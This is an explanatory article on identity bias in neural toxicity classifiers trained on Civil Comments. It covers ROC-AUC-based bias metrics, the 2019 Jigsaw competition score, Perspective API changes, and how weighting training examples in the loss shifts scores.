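# Loss functions for reducing identity bias in neural toxicity classifiers, and their cost in ROC-AUC

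## How toxicity classifiers come to treat identity words as abuse

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a written comment from 0 to 1, with higher scores for comments that readers would probably find abusive. News sites and forums use the scores to hide comments or sort them for human moderators. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on large collections of comments that people have rated.

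Toxicity classifiers often give high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mention certain groups. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), who worked at Google's Jigsaw unit, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early versions of their classifier rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. In *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, the journalist Roberts (2017) cited a test in which "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% and "I am a man" scored very low. *Conversation—AI*, a set of Jigsaw slides by Vasserman, lists scores of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a plain definition of the word "Muslim".

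The identity subgroup for a given identity is the set of comments that mention it, whoever wrote them, and the background is the set of comments that do not. Identity bias is a difference in a classifier's scores or errors caused by the mention of an identity rather than by toxicity. The harm depends on how a site uses the scores. If a classifier scores comments with the word "gay" too high, a site that deletes every comment above a certain score makes it harder to discuss gay people at all, as Dixon and colleagues point out. If the site instead reviews all comments before publication, highest scores first, the same bias gets comments with the word "gay" published sooner than others.

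### The Perspective API

Jigsaw released its classifier to the public in 2017 as the Perspective API, a free service that scores text sent by other programs. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and identifies 241 research papers that use or study it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used the API to check their language models' output and reduce harmful training data, as Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman explained in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

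Jigsaw's Perspective service closes on 31 December 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason. Identity bias persisted despite years of work on the service. Hartmann and colleagues cite later audits in which it still flagged LGBTQIA+ content disproportionately. The data Jigsaw published will remain in use after the closure. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public contests.

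### From votes to labels

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a ...". It showed each comment to up to ten annotators, and some to many more. The annotators chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", according to the contest instructions copied in notebook.community's *Conversations Toxicity Detection*. A comment's toxicity score is the share of annotators who chose "Toxic" or "Very Toxic". The label is toxic (1) if the score is at least 0.5 and non-toxic (0) otherwise.

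*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives two examples from the data. "Who would read a book by a woman." has a score of 0.83, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so it is labelled toxic. "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" has a score of 0.0. The threshold discards some information, since a comment that four in ten annotators found toxic gets the same label as one that none of them did.

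### The Civil Comments data

Most research on identity bias in toxicity classifiers uses comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in that ran on about 50 English-language news sites. When the company shut down in 2017, it released its archive. Jigsaw added labels for toxicity and identity, and in 2019 used the data for a public machine-learning competition on Kaggle. The TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists 1,804,874 comments for training, 97,320 for validation and 97,320 for testing. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that about 8% of the comments are toxic.

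Only 405,130 of the training comments, or 22%, have identity labels. For these, Jigsaw asked annotators which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities the comment mentioned. Human labelling catches phrases that a search for identity words would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Jigsaw used a model to pick some of these comments because they were likely to mention an identity, so they are not a random sample. The other 78% have no identity labels, but many of them may well mention a group, so a missing label is not equivalent to a label of zero.

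Toxicity rates differ widely between identities. The following figures are from *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019).

| Identity mentioned | Comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 17,161 | 19.7% |
| Gay or lesbian | 11,060 | 19.0% |
| White | 28,831 | 17.8% |
| Muslim | 21,323 | 14.9% |
| Jewish | 7,669 | 10.3% |
| Male | 64,544 | 9.6% |
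| Female | 55,048 | 9.1% |
| Christian | 40,697 | 5.6% |

Other counts are higher. Borkan and colleagues found that 28.4% of comments mentioning gay or lesbian people were toxic, and Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, found 28.3% in the full two million comments. For comments that mention black people, *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) gives about 28%, against 11% overall. Vaidya and Borkan counted almost the same number of comments mentioning gay or lesbian people (11,060 and 10,997), so their disagreement is hard to explain by a different choice of comments. The higher figure has more support, but on either figure, comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic at more than twice the average rate.

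### How a recurrent network produces a score

Many of the networks trained on these data are recurrent, which means they process a comment one word at a time. The network of Vaidya and colleagues, a typical example, first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. The embeddings then enter a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a running summary of the comment, called the hidden state, and updates it at every word. Learned multipliers between 0 and 1, called gates, control how much of the old summary stays and how much of the new word enters. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has fewer gates. A bidirectional network makes a second pass from the last word to the first and joins the two hidden states for each word.

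Attention then combines the hidden states into a single summary of the comment. If hₘ is the hidden state at word m and W is a set of learned numbers, the weight of that word is

aₘ = exp(tanh(W·hₘ)) / Σⱼ exp(tanh(W·hⱼ)),

and the summary is the weighted sum Σₘ aₘhₘ. The weights add up to 1. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, one word can count for at most about seven times as much as another. Further layers reduce the summary to one number z, and the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into a score between 0 and 1.

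Training consists of adjusting all the learned numbers so as to lower a loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a comment with label y (1 or 0) and score p, it equals

−[y·ln(p) + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)].

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the comment is toxic and 2.30 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes produce much larger losses. Plain training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of this loss over all comments, regardless of group.

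### Why the identity word raises the score

Suppose a network's only input is whether a comment mentions black people. If a share q of the comments that mention black people is toxic and the network gives them all the score p, their average cross-entropy loss is −q·ln(p) − (1 − q)·ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when p = q, the group's toxicity rate. With the figures of Vaidya and colleagues, the best score is 0.20 for a comment that mentions black people, 0.06 for one that mentions Christians, and 0.08 for a comment about which nothing is known.

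Raising the score from 0.08 to 0.20 on comments that mention black people lowers their average loss from 0.57 to 0.50. For the four in five that are harmless, the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.22, but for the toxic ones it falls from 2.53 to 1.61. Plain training minimizes only the average, so it raises the score for all of them.

A score of 0.20 would not get a comment deleted, but a real network combines the identity word with the rest of the text. Raising the score from 0.08 to 0.20 multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 2.9. If the network treats the word as independent evidence, adding it to a blunt but harmless comment could raise that comment's score from 0.30 to 0.55, which is above the threshold for deletion.

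Dixon and colleagues studied the Wikipedia discussion comments on which Jigsaw trained its early classifier. They found the word "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a classifier would be justified in scoring a comment above 0.5 based on that word alone. The sentence "I am a gay man" contains hardly any other evidence that would lower the score.

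Accurate labels are enough to produce this bias, and wrong labels were not its main cause. Google states that Jigsaw audited the ratings and found them correct, since most of the training comments with identity terms really were toxic. The published word frequencies don't support that claim for every group. They imply that about 19% of comments containing "muslim" and 11% of those containing "black" were toxic. Annotators' own biases can add to the problem.

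A network with an LSTM and attention can distinguish "gay people are gross" from "I am a gay person", but learning to do so reduces the training loss very little unless the data contains enough harmless examples. Networks that aren't recurrent have the same fault. Duchêne and colleagues compared sixteen networks of several kinds on Civil Comments and found that all of them tended to mistake harmless identity comments for insults, to different degrees.

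### Errors and ROC-AUC

A site that acts on the scores has to choose a threshold. A harmless comment that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a toxic comment that scores below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of toxic comments caught against the share of harmless comments flagged, for every possible threshold.

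ROC-AUC, the area under that curve, is also the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. For example, if two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-toxic comments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment. Only the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of about 0.5. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

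Overall AUC, computed on the whole test set, is a poor way to detect identity bias. By Vaidya's count, harmless comments that mention gay or lesbian people make up about 0.5% of all harmless comments. In a test set with the same composition, a classifier could score every one of them as more toxic than every toxic comment and lose only about 0.005 of overall AUC. Jigsaw's later metrics therefore measure AUC separately on comments selected by the identity they mention.

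### Adding data, and what the loss can do instead

Jigsaw's first remedy was to change the training data. Dixon and colleagues started from 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments and checked 51 identity terms for excess toxicity. For the worst affected terms, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. They assumed these passages were harmless, and in a check of 1,000, 99.5% were. They balanced the additions by length because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained the same network with 4,620 randomly chosen passages, and they repeated every training run ten times.

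The test for bias used 77,000 artificial sentences built from templates such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything". The bias score was the sum, over all identity terms, of the gap between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. It fell by more than a quarter, from 74.13 to 52.94, with the targeted passages but rose to 77.72 with the random ones, so extra text alone does not explain the improvement. With the targeted passages, overall AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

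This method worked less well on real comments. Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first version with a later one that used it, and found that the improvement on Civil Comments was mostly limited to comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most text. Results did not improve for subgroups such as black and Asian, for which Jigsaw had added no text.

The method requires harmless text about each group, in roughly the style of the comments to be classified. Dixon and colleagues used encyclopaedia articles because harmless comments containing identity words were rare, and they judged that collecting and labelling more could be prohibitively expensive or impossible.

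Changing the loss changes how much each error counts in training, without altering the comments. In its simplest form this is close to changing the data, since tripling the weight of a harmless comment adds exactly as much to the total loss as including two more copies of it. But some loss terms grow with the difference between two groups' average scores, or with the number of toxic–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order. These terms depend on many comments at once, so no set of extra examples can reproduce them. The developer can also set the strength of the correction with a single number, retrain, and see how much overall AUC falls with each improvement for a subgroup. However, a loss cannot supply harmless sentences that the data set lacks, and a loss that treats groups differently requires information about which comments belong to each group. That information is missing for more than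 three quarters of the Civil Comments training data.

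## Measuring identity bias with ROC-AUC

Borkan and colleagues measure identity bias by splitting the test comments into four sets for each identity: toxic and non-toxic comments in the subgroup, and toxic and non-toxic comments in the background. They then compute ROC-AUC for three combinations of a toxic set and a non-toxic set. In the names of these measures, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means non-toxic.

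| Measure | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the identity |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless mentions of the identity score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments about the identity score too low |

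Take eight comments with these invented scores:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.70 |
| Subgroup | 0.40, 0.75 | 0.65, 0.90 |

Each measure compares two toxic comments with two non-toxic ones, which makes four pairs. Within the subgroup, the toxic comment at 0.65 scores below the non-toxic one at 0.75. The other three pairs are in the right order, so Subgroup AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. The non-toxic subgroup comment at 0.75 outscores both toxic background comments, so BPSN AUC is 2/4, or 0.50. Both toxic subgroup comments outscore both non-toxic background comments, so BNSP AUC is 4/4, or 1.00.

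A BPSN AUC of 0.50 means the classifier does no better than chance at separating harmless comments about this group from toxic background comments. Overall AUC, across all sixteen pairs, is 13/16, or 0.81. If the test set had a thousand times as many background comments with the same scores, overall AUC would be close to 1, but the three subgroup measures would not change.

These AUCs would also stay the same if every toxic comment in the subgroup appeared twice. This matters for Civil Comments because the share of toxic comments differs greatly between identities.

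### The Average Equality Gap

The three AUC measures fall only when a harmless comment scores higher than a toxic one. Suppose that harmless background comments score between 0.1 and 0.2, harmless subgroup comments between 0.3 and 0.4, and all toxic comments above 0.6. All three AUCs are then 1, but a site that deletes everything above 0.25 would delete every harmless subgroup comment and no harmless background comments.

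To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the Average Equality Gap (AEG), which compares comments that have the same label. For toxic comments it is

Positive AEG = 1/2 − P(a random toxic background comment outscores a random toxic subgroup comment).

Negative AEG is the same quantity for non-toxic comments. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means the subgroup's comments tend to score higher. In the eight-comment example, the background comment scores higher in one of the four toxic pairs (0.70 against 0.65), so Positive AEG is 0.25. No background comment scores higher in the non-toxic pairs, so Negative AEG is 0.5. Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as an area between two curves, but that definition gives the opposite sign to the values in their results tables.

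They tested all five measures on simulated scores, changing the subgroup's scores in a different way each time.

| Change to the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift up | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Large shift up | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Large shift down | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic and harmless scores closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
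| Wider spread, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wider spread, some overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

The small upward shift hardly affects the AUCs, but both gaps are large. None of the five measures detects the wider spread without overlap. That spread could still do harm, because a site with a low threshold would flag the harmless subgroup comments with the highest scores. The AEG also doesn't measure the size of a difference, since it is 0.5 whenever every subgroup comment outscores every background comment with the same label, however far apart the scores are.

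The two kinds of measure can give different results for the same change to a model. Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first version with a later one for which Jigsaw had added harmless text. On template sentences with the word "gay", BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84, but Negative AEG barely moved, from 0.48 to 0.47. Most of the harmless sentences with "gay" now scored below the toxic ones, but they still scored higher than other harmless sentences in about 97% of pairs. For "black", BPSN AUC rose from 0.99 to 1.0, while Negative AEG got worse, from 0.26 to 0.32.

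On real comments, Negative AEG tended to be above zero and Positive AEG below it, so harmless comments about an identity scored higher than other harmless comments, and toxic comments about an identity scored lower than other toxic comments. Lowering all scores for a group would reduce the gap for harmless comments but widen it for toxic ones.

### Why Jigsaw dropped pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues originally proposed a single measure for each group, pinned AUC. It is the ROC-AUC on a test set made up half of subgroup comments and half of comments drawn at random from all the test data. The same team, joined by Borkan, later advised against it. Their paper *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) showed that pinned AUC depends on how many of the subgroup's comments are toxic.

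Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs: the three subgroup measures and the AUC of the random half. Each is weighted by its share of the toxic–harmless pairs. If 50% of the comments in each half of the test set are toxic, each AUC has a weight of 25%. Otherwise the weights shift, which changes pinned AUC even if the classifier stays the same.

The team demonstrated this with 1,514 template sentences containing "gay", half of them toxic. They removed half of the harmless ones at random, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Pinned AUC for Perspective's first version rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed. Removing these sentences cuts the weight of BPSN AUC, by far the worst of the four values, from 25% to about 17%, and raises the weight of BNSP AUC, which was 1.0, to about 34%.

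On Civil Comments, pinned AUC would give the least weight to false alarms about the groups that commenters attack most, where bias is most likely. With the toxicity rates that Vaidya and colleagues counted and an overall rate of 8%, BPSN AUC would have a weight of about 30% for comments that mention Christians but only 14% for comments that mention gay or lesbian people. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, still presents pinned AUC as a way to rank groups by the bias against them. Such a ranking is sound only if the groups have equal shares of toxic comments.

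### The competition score

Jigsaw needed a single number to rank the entries in its 2019 contest, which attracted more than 3,000 teams. Morzhov (2020), in *Avoiding Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification with Neural Networks*, gives the formula. With all four weights set to 0.25, it is

score = 0.25·(overall AUC) + 0.25·M(Subgroup AUCs) + 0.25·M(BPSN AUCs) + 0.25·M(BNSP AUCs).

M is a power mean over the N identities. For the values m₁ to m_N it equals

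M = [(m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m_Nᵖ) / N]^(1/p), with p = −5.

The evaluation includes only identities with more than 500 comments in the test set, according to the contest instructions on notebook.community. Nine identities met this threshold: the eight in the table of toxicity rates above, and psychiatric or mental illness.

With p = 1, M would be the ordinary average. With p = −5, low values count for more, because a small number raised to the power −5 becomes large. Suppose that eight identities have a Subgroup AUC of 0.94 and the ninth has 0.70. Raised to the power −5, these scores become 1.36 and 5.95. The average of the nine results is 1.87, so M is 1.87 to the power −1/5, or 0.882. The ordinary average is 0.913, so M is about twice as far below 0.94.

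Competitors therefore gain more by raising the weak group's AUC. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 adds 0.019 to the power mean, while raising one of the others from 0.94 to 0.99 adds only 0.003. The effect is much smaller when the gap between groups is modest. If the weak group has an AUC of 0.85, the power mean is 0.927 and the ordinary average is 0.930. A small gain for the weak group then raises the power mean only about 1.8 times as much as the same gain for another group.

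The competition score can also rise without any benefit to a subgroup, because a quarter of it is overall AUC. Morzhov's best single network, a version of the language model BERT, scored 0.9439 on the test data, and a combination of six networks scored 0.9460. That 0.0021 difference could come entirely from a rise of 0.0084 in overall AUC. Morzhov reports only the competition score, so readers cannot tell whether the subgroup measures improved.

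BPSN AUC can rise even when harmless identity comments don't score any lower. In the eight-comment example, raising the toxic background comment's score from 0.70 to 0.80 puts it above the harmless subgroup comment at 0.75. This raises BPSN AUC from 0.50 to 0.75, although the scores of comments that mention the identity don't change. A site with a fixed threshold would delete the same harmless comments as before.

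The four parts of the score can also offset one another. The power mean penalises uneven results between identities, but the formula then averages the three kinds of measure with overall AUC. A loss function that lowers the power mean of BNSP AUCs by 0.02 and raises that of BPSN AUCs by 0.02 leaves the score unchanged, even though it results in more missed attacks and fewer false alarms.

### Reading published results

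Papers summarise these measures in different ways. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) reports the average of each AUC across identity terms, while Morzhov reports the competition score. Others give a "generalised" AUC, which could be the power mean of one measure or the whole competition score. Jigsaw's own slides for the 2019 Data Council conference loosely describe the score as a generalised mean of the three bias AUCs and overall AUC, without separating the power means from the final average.

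If a paper's "generalised" AUC is higher than its average Subgroup AUC, it cannot be the power mean of the Subgroup AUCs, because a power mean with p = −5 never exceeds the ordinary average of the same values. It is probably the whole competition score, which overall AUC and BNSP AUC tend to raise. For example, with power means of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.95 for Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC and an overall AUC of 0.97, the competition score is 0.925. A reader who mistook that score for the Subgroup power mean would overestimate the mean by 0.045.

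Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of automated hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. According to a summary by Vergani (2026) in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 44.6% reported computing costs. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness.

### Small subgroups

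With the contest's minimum of 500 comments, Subgroup AUC can vary a lot by chance. If 10% of the comments are toxic, it depends on just 50 toxic comments. For a true AUC of 0.85, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07.

Comparisons between two classifiers can be more precise, because both score the same comments and an unusually hard sample lowers both results. A method for this is the stratified paired bootstrap, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) applies to loan decisions. For toxicity scores it would work as follows:

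1. Draw comments at random from each of the four sets, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample has as many comments from each set as the original.
2. Compute the AUC of both classifiers on this sample and note the difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If that range includes zero, the test data do not show which classifier is better for the group. Nine identities and three measures give 27 such comparisons, so even if two classifiers were equally good, one or two of the ranges would be expected to exclude zero by chance.

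Resampling cannot make up for a lack of data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that bootstrap intervals for very small groups are off-centre and too narrow. Many of the resamples contain no cases of some kind, such as group members whom the classifier flags. That finding concerns error rates at a threshold, but AUC has a similar weakness. If a subgroup has six toxic comments, every resample draws its toxic comments for that subgroup from the same six. For single-digit counts, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) replaces these intervals with Bayesian ones, which combine the counts with a prior assumption about the proportions.

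Bootstrap intervals also leave out differences between training runs. A network trained with a different random seed produces slightly different scores, so a fair test of a loss function needs several runs with each loss, like the ten that Dixon and colleagues used.

### Template sentences

Template sentences avoid the problem of small groups, since a program can generate any number of them for each identity. Their labels are also reliable, and any difference in score between two versions of a sentence must come from the identity word. Borkan and colleagues reused the 77,000 sentences from Dixon and colleagues.

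Template sentences are much easier to classify than real comments. Even the 20 terms with the worst results had Subgroup AUCs between 0.98 and 1.0 with Perspective's first version. Real comments gave lower values and larger differences between groups, though the worst-scoring groups were broadly the same in both tests. Templates can therefore show that a word strongly affects a classifier's scores, but good results on them are weak evidence that the classifier treats real discussions fairly.

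The measured bias also depends on the choice of test sentences. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, wrote 33 sentences containing the word "person", ranging from friendly to hostile, and replaced that word with terms from tweets in seven countries. Strong insults gave every sentence a high Perspective score. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the score most in sentences that originally scored in the middle of the range. A test that uses only very friendly and very hostile sentences would underestimate this bias, and an average over all 33 would hide where it is strongest. Many sites also set their thresholds in the middle of the range.

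Lists of identity terms also have gaps. Ghosh and colleagues found that "You are a Tamilian!" received a toxicity score of 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" received 0.17. The identity labels in Civil Comments have no category for Tamils, so a classifier could score perfectly on every measure described here and still have this bias.

### From rankings to decisions

AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it stays the same whichever one or two a site uses, even though the classifier's errors change. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the eight-comment example flags one of the two harmless subgroup comments and neither of the harmless background comments. At 0.8, it flags no harmless comments but misses three of the four toxic ones.

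Some wrongly ordered pairs never affect a decision. If a site has only enough moderators to check the highest-scoring 10% of comments, the order of the other 90% doesn't affect what they check. A loss function could raise BPSN AUC by improving that lower part of the ranking while the same harmless comments stay in the top 10%.

Error rates at a threshold measure the classifier's decisions directly. The false positive equality difference (FPED), a bias score from Dixon and colleagues, adds up the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The false negative equality difference (FNED) does the same for missed toxic comments. However, a different threshold can change both scores drastically. Both would also be zero for a classifier that flags nothing, since its error rates are the same for every term, so a report also needs to give the share of toxic comments caught.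 Borkan and colleagues left the best choice of threshold as an open problem. For a loss function that a site might use, the most informative report would give the AUC measures along with each subgroup's false-positive and false-negative rates at the intended threshold.

### Comparisons with Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues found 83 papers that used Perspective as a baseline, but its scores changed over time. Jigsaw retrained it without a public record of the changes, and users could not request a version that would not change.

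*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how Perspective's ratings changed on about 99,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test language models. Perspective had rated 21,744 of them as toxic by 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper's text says 49%). The paper also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity, although its output had not changed.

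Such changes can make a new classifier's advantage look much larger than it is. Morzhov compared a recurrent network with an old version of Perspective on eight short sentences. Perspective scored "I am a gay black woman" at 0.87, the same figure Roberts had reported in 2017, and the new network scored it at 0.13. Morzhov adds that Perspective's scores had improved greatly by February 2020 and were close to the new network's. The comparison therefore shows an improvement over the old version, but hardly any over the version in use when the paper came out.

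Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores on a data set in which half the comments were toxic. Even if the scores were accurate for that data set, a comment in Civil Comments that scored 0.9 would have only about a 44% chance of being toxic, because 8% of comments there are toxic. Researchers still often counted a text as toxic if it scored above a fixed threshold such as 0.7, and many did not report the threshold.

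Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore older texts before comparing results. Rescoring will be impossible once Perspective closes. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, but they recommend using them only for historical comparisons. A better baseline for testing a loss function is the same network trained on the same data with an ordinary loss, since any consistent difference between the two must then come from the loss.

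## Weighting training examples in the loss

The simplest way to change the loss is to multiply each comment's cross-entropy by a weight. If comment i has cross-entropy Lᵢ and weight wᵢ, training on N comments minimises

(1/N)·Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ.

Standard training gives every example a weight of 1. To reduce identity bias, developers usually raise the weight of non-toxic comments that mention an identity, because the classifier tends to score those too high. The trained classifier doesn't need identity labels because its only input is the text.

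### How far a weight lowers the score

Take a set of subgroup comments that the network cannot tell apart, a share p of which is toxic. Plain training gives them all the score p. If the non-toxic ones have weight c, a score of s produces an average loss of −p·ln(s) − c(1 − p)·ln(1 − s). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/s = c(1 − p)/(1 − s), so the best score is

s = p / (p + c(1 − p)).

The odds of toxicity, s/(1 − s), are then p/(1 − p) divided by c, so the log-odds fall by ln c for any p. With c = 3, the weight that Vaidya and colleagues used, they fall by 1.10.

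| Score with plain training | Score with c = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.077 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |

Clear insults still score high, but ambiguous comments score much lower. A site that deletes comments scoring 0.5 or more would delete a subgroup comment only if it would have scored at least 0.75 without the weighting. The scores also lose their calibration, since half of the subgroup comments that score 0.25 are toxic.

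A single weight for all identities lowers all their log-odds equally, so the differences between identities remain. To bring a group's average score to 0.08, the average for all comments, its weight must equal the group's odds of toxicity divided by the overall odds. The toxicity rates that Vaidya and colleagues counted give weights of 2.8 for comments that mention black people, 2.0 for Muslims and 0.7 for Christians. A weight of 3 for every identity would push most groups below the average.

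### What happens to the AUC measures

A uniform shift keeps the order of scores within the subgroup and within the background, so Subgroup AUC stays the same. Harmless subgroup comments fall relative to toxic background comments, which raises BPSN AUC. Toxic subgroup comments also fall relative to harmless background comments, which lowers BNSP AUC. Applying the formula to the eight invented comments from the previous section gives these values:

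| Weight c | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

With a weight of 3, the harmless subgroup comment at 0.75 falls to 0.50, below both toxic background comments. With a weight of 5, the toxic subgroup comment at 0.65 falls to 0.27, below a harmless background comment at 0.35. Overall AUC can rise here only because the original scores were poor. If each score equalled the true chance that such a comment is toxic, the ranking would already be the best possible, and no shift could raise overall AUC.

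In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) found a similar pattern on real comments. They trained one BERT network on 360,975 ordinary Civil Comments and another on the same number of comments with little or no labelled mention of any identity. This amounts to giving identity comments a weight of zero, so the second network had little chance to learn that identity words often accompany abuse.

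| Identity | Training data | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian | Ordinary | 0.861 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| Gay or lesbian | Without identity comments | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Black | Ordinary | 0.866 | 0.850 | 0.977 |
| Black | Without identity comments | 0.837 | 0.913 | 0.955 |
| Christian | Ordinary | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.973 |
| Christian | Without identity comments | 0.927 | 0.973 | 0.935 |

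BPSN AUC rose and BNSP AUC fell, as expected from a downward shift in scores for comments mentioning these groups. Subgroup AUC also fell, which a uniform shift cannot explain. The second network was trained on few attacks on these groups and was worse at distinguishing them from harmless mentions. Overall AUC was 0.973 without the identity comments and 0.970 with them, so it did not reveal the problem.

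The second network's training data probably still contained many identity mentions. Bikkanur and Zorian drew it from about 1.29 million comments, most of which had no identity labels.

### When the shift is not uniform

Missing identity labels weaken a weight's effect. Suppose a developer trains on all of Civil Comments, treats a missing identity label as "no identity" and gives labelled non-toxic identity comments a weight of 3. If only 22% of the harmless comments that mention gay people have labels, their average weight is 0.22 × 3 + 0.78 × 1 = 1.44. A score of 0.20 then falls to 0.148, instead of the 0.077 it would reach if all of them were labelled. The weight's true effect would be somewhat larger, because Jigsaw favoured likely identity mentions when choosing comments to label.

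The shift in scores also depends on how well the network recognises an identity mention. It can easily learn to lower the score for comments containing "gay", but it may lower the score less for comments containing a rarer phrase. It may also somewhat lower the score for comments that resemble the weighted ones but mention no identity.

A small network also can't score every kind of comment as well as possible, and the weights influence which errors training reduces. If harmless comments that mention an identity count three times as much in the loss, the network may learn more about the surrounding words that make them harmless, which can raise Subgroup AUC. Subgroup AUC can also fall if the network gets worse at scoring toxic comments about the same group.

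### Weights inversely proportional to group size

Another common scheme divides the training comments into four groups by label and identity mention, and gives each comment a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. Each group then contributes equally to the total weight. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* counts the comments with identity labels in each group, which leads to these weights, scaled to an average of 1:

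| Group | Comments | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mentions an identity | 33,833 | 2.99 |
| Non-toxic, mentions an identity | 192,401 | 0.53 |
| Toxic, no identity | 12,202 | 8.30 |
| Non-toxic, no identity | 166,694 | 0.61 |

Harmless identity comments get the smallest weight, even though the correction is meant to protect them. The scheme raises their scores less than it raises those of background comments, so they end up lower relative to the background.

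If 18% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, as with comments that mention white people, and 8% of background comments are toxic, the weights multiply the odds of toxicity by 0.82/0.18 = 4.6 in the subgroup and by 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 in the background. Relative to the background, the subgroup's odds fall by a factor of 2.5 and its log-odds fall by 0.93. This has the same effect on the three subgroup AUCs as a weight of 2.5 on harmless subgroup comments alone.

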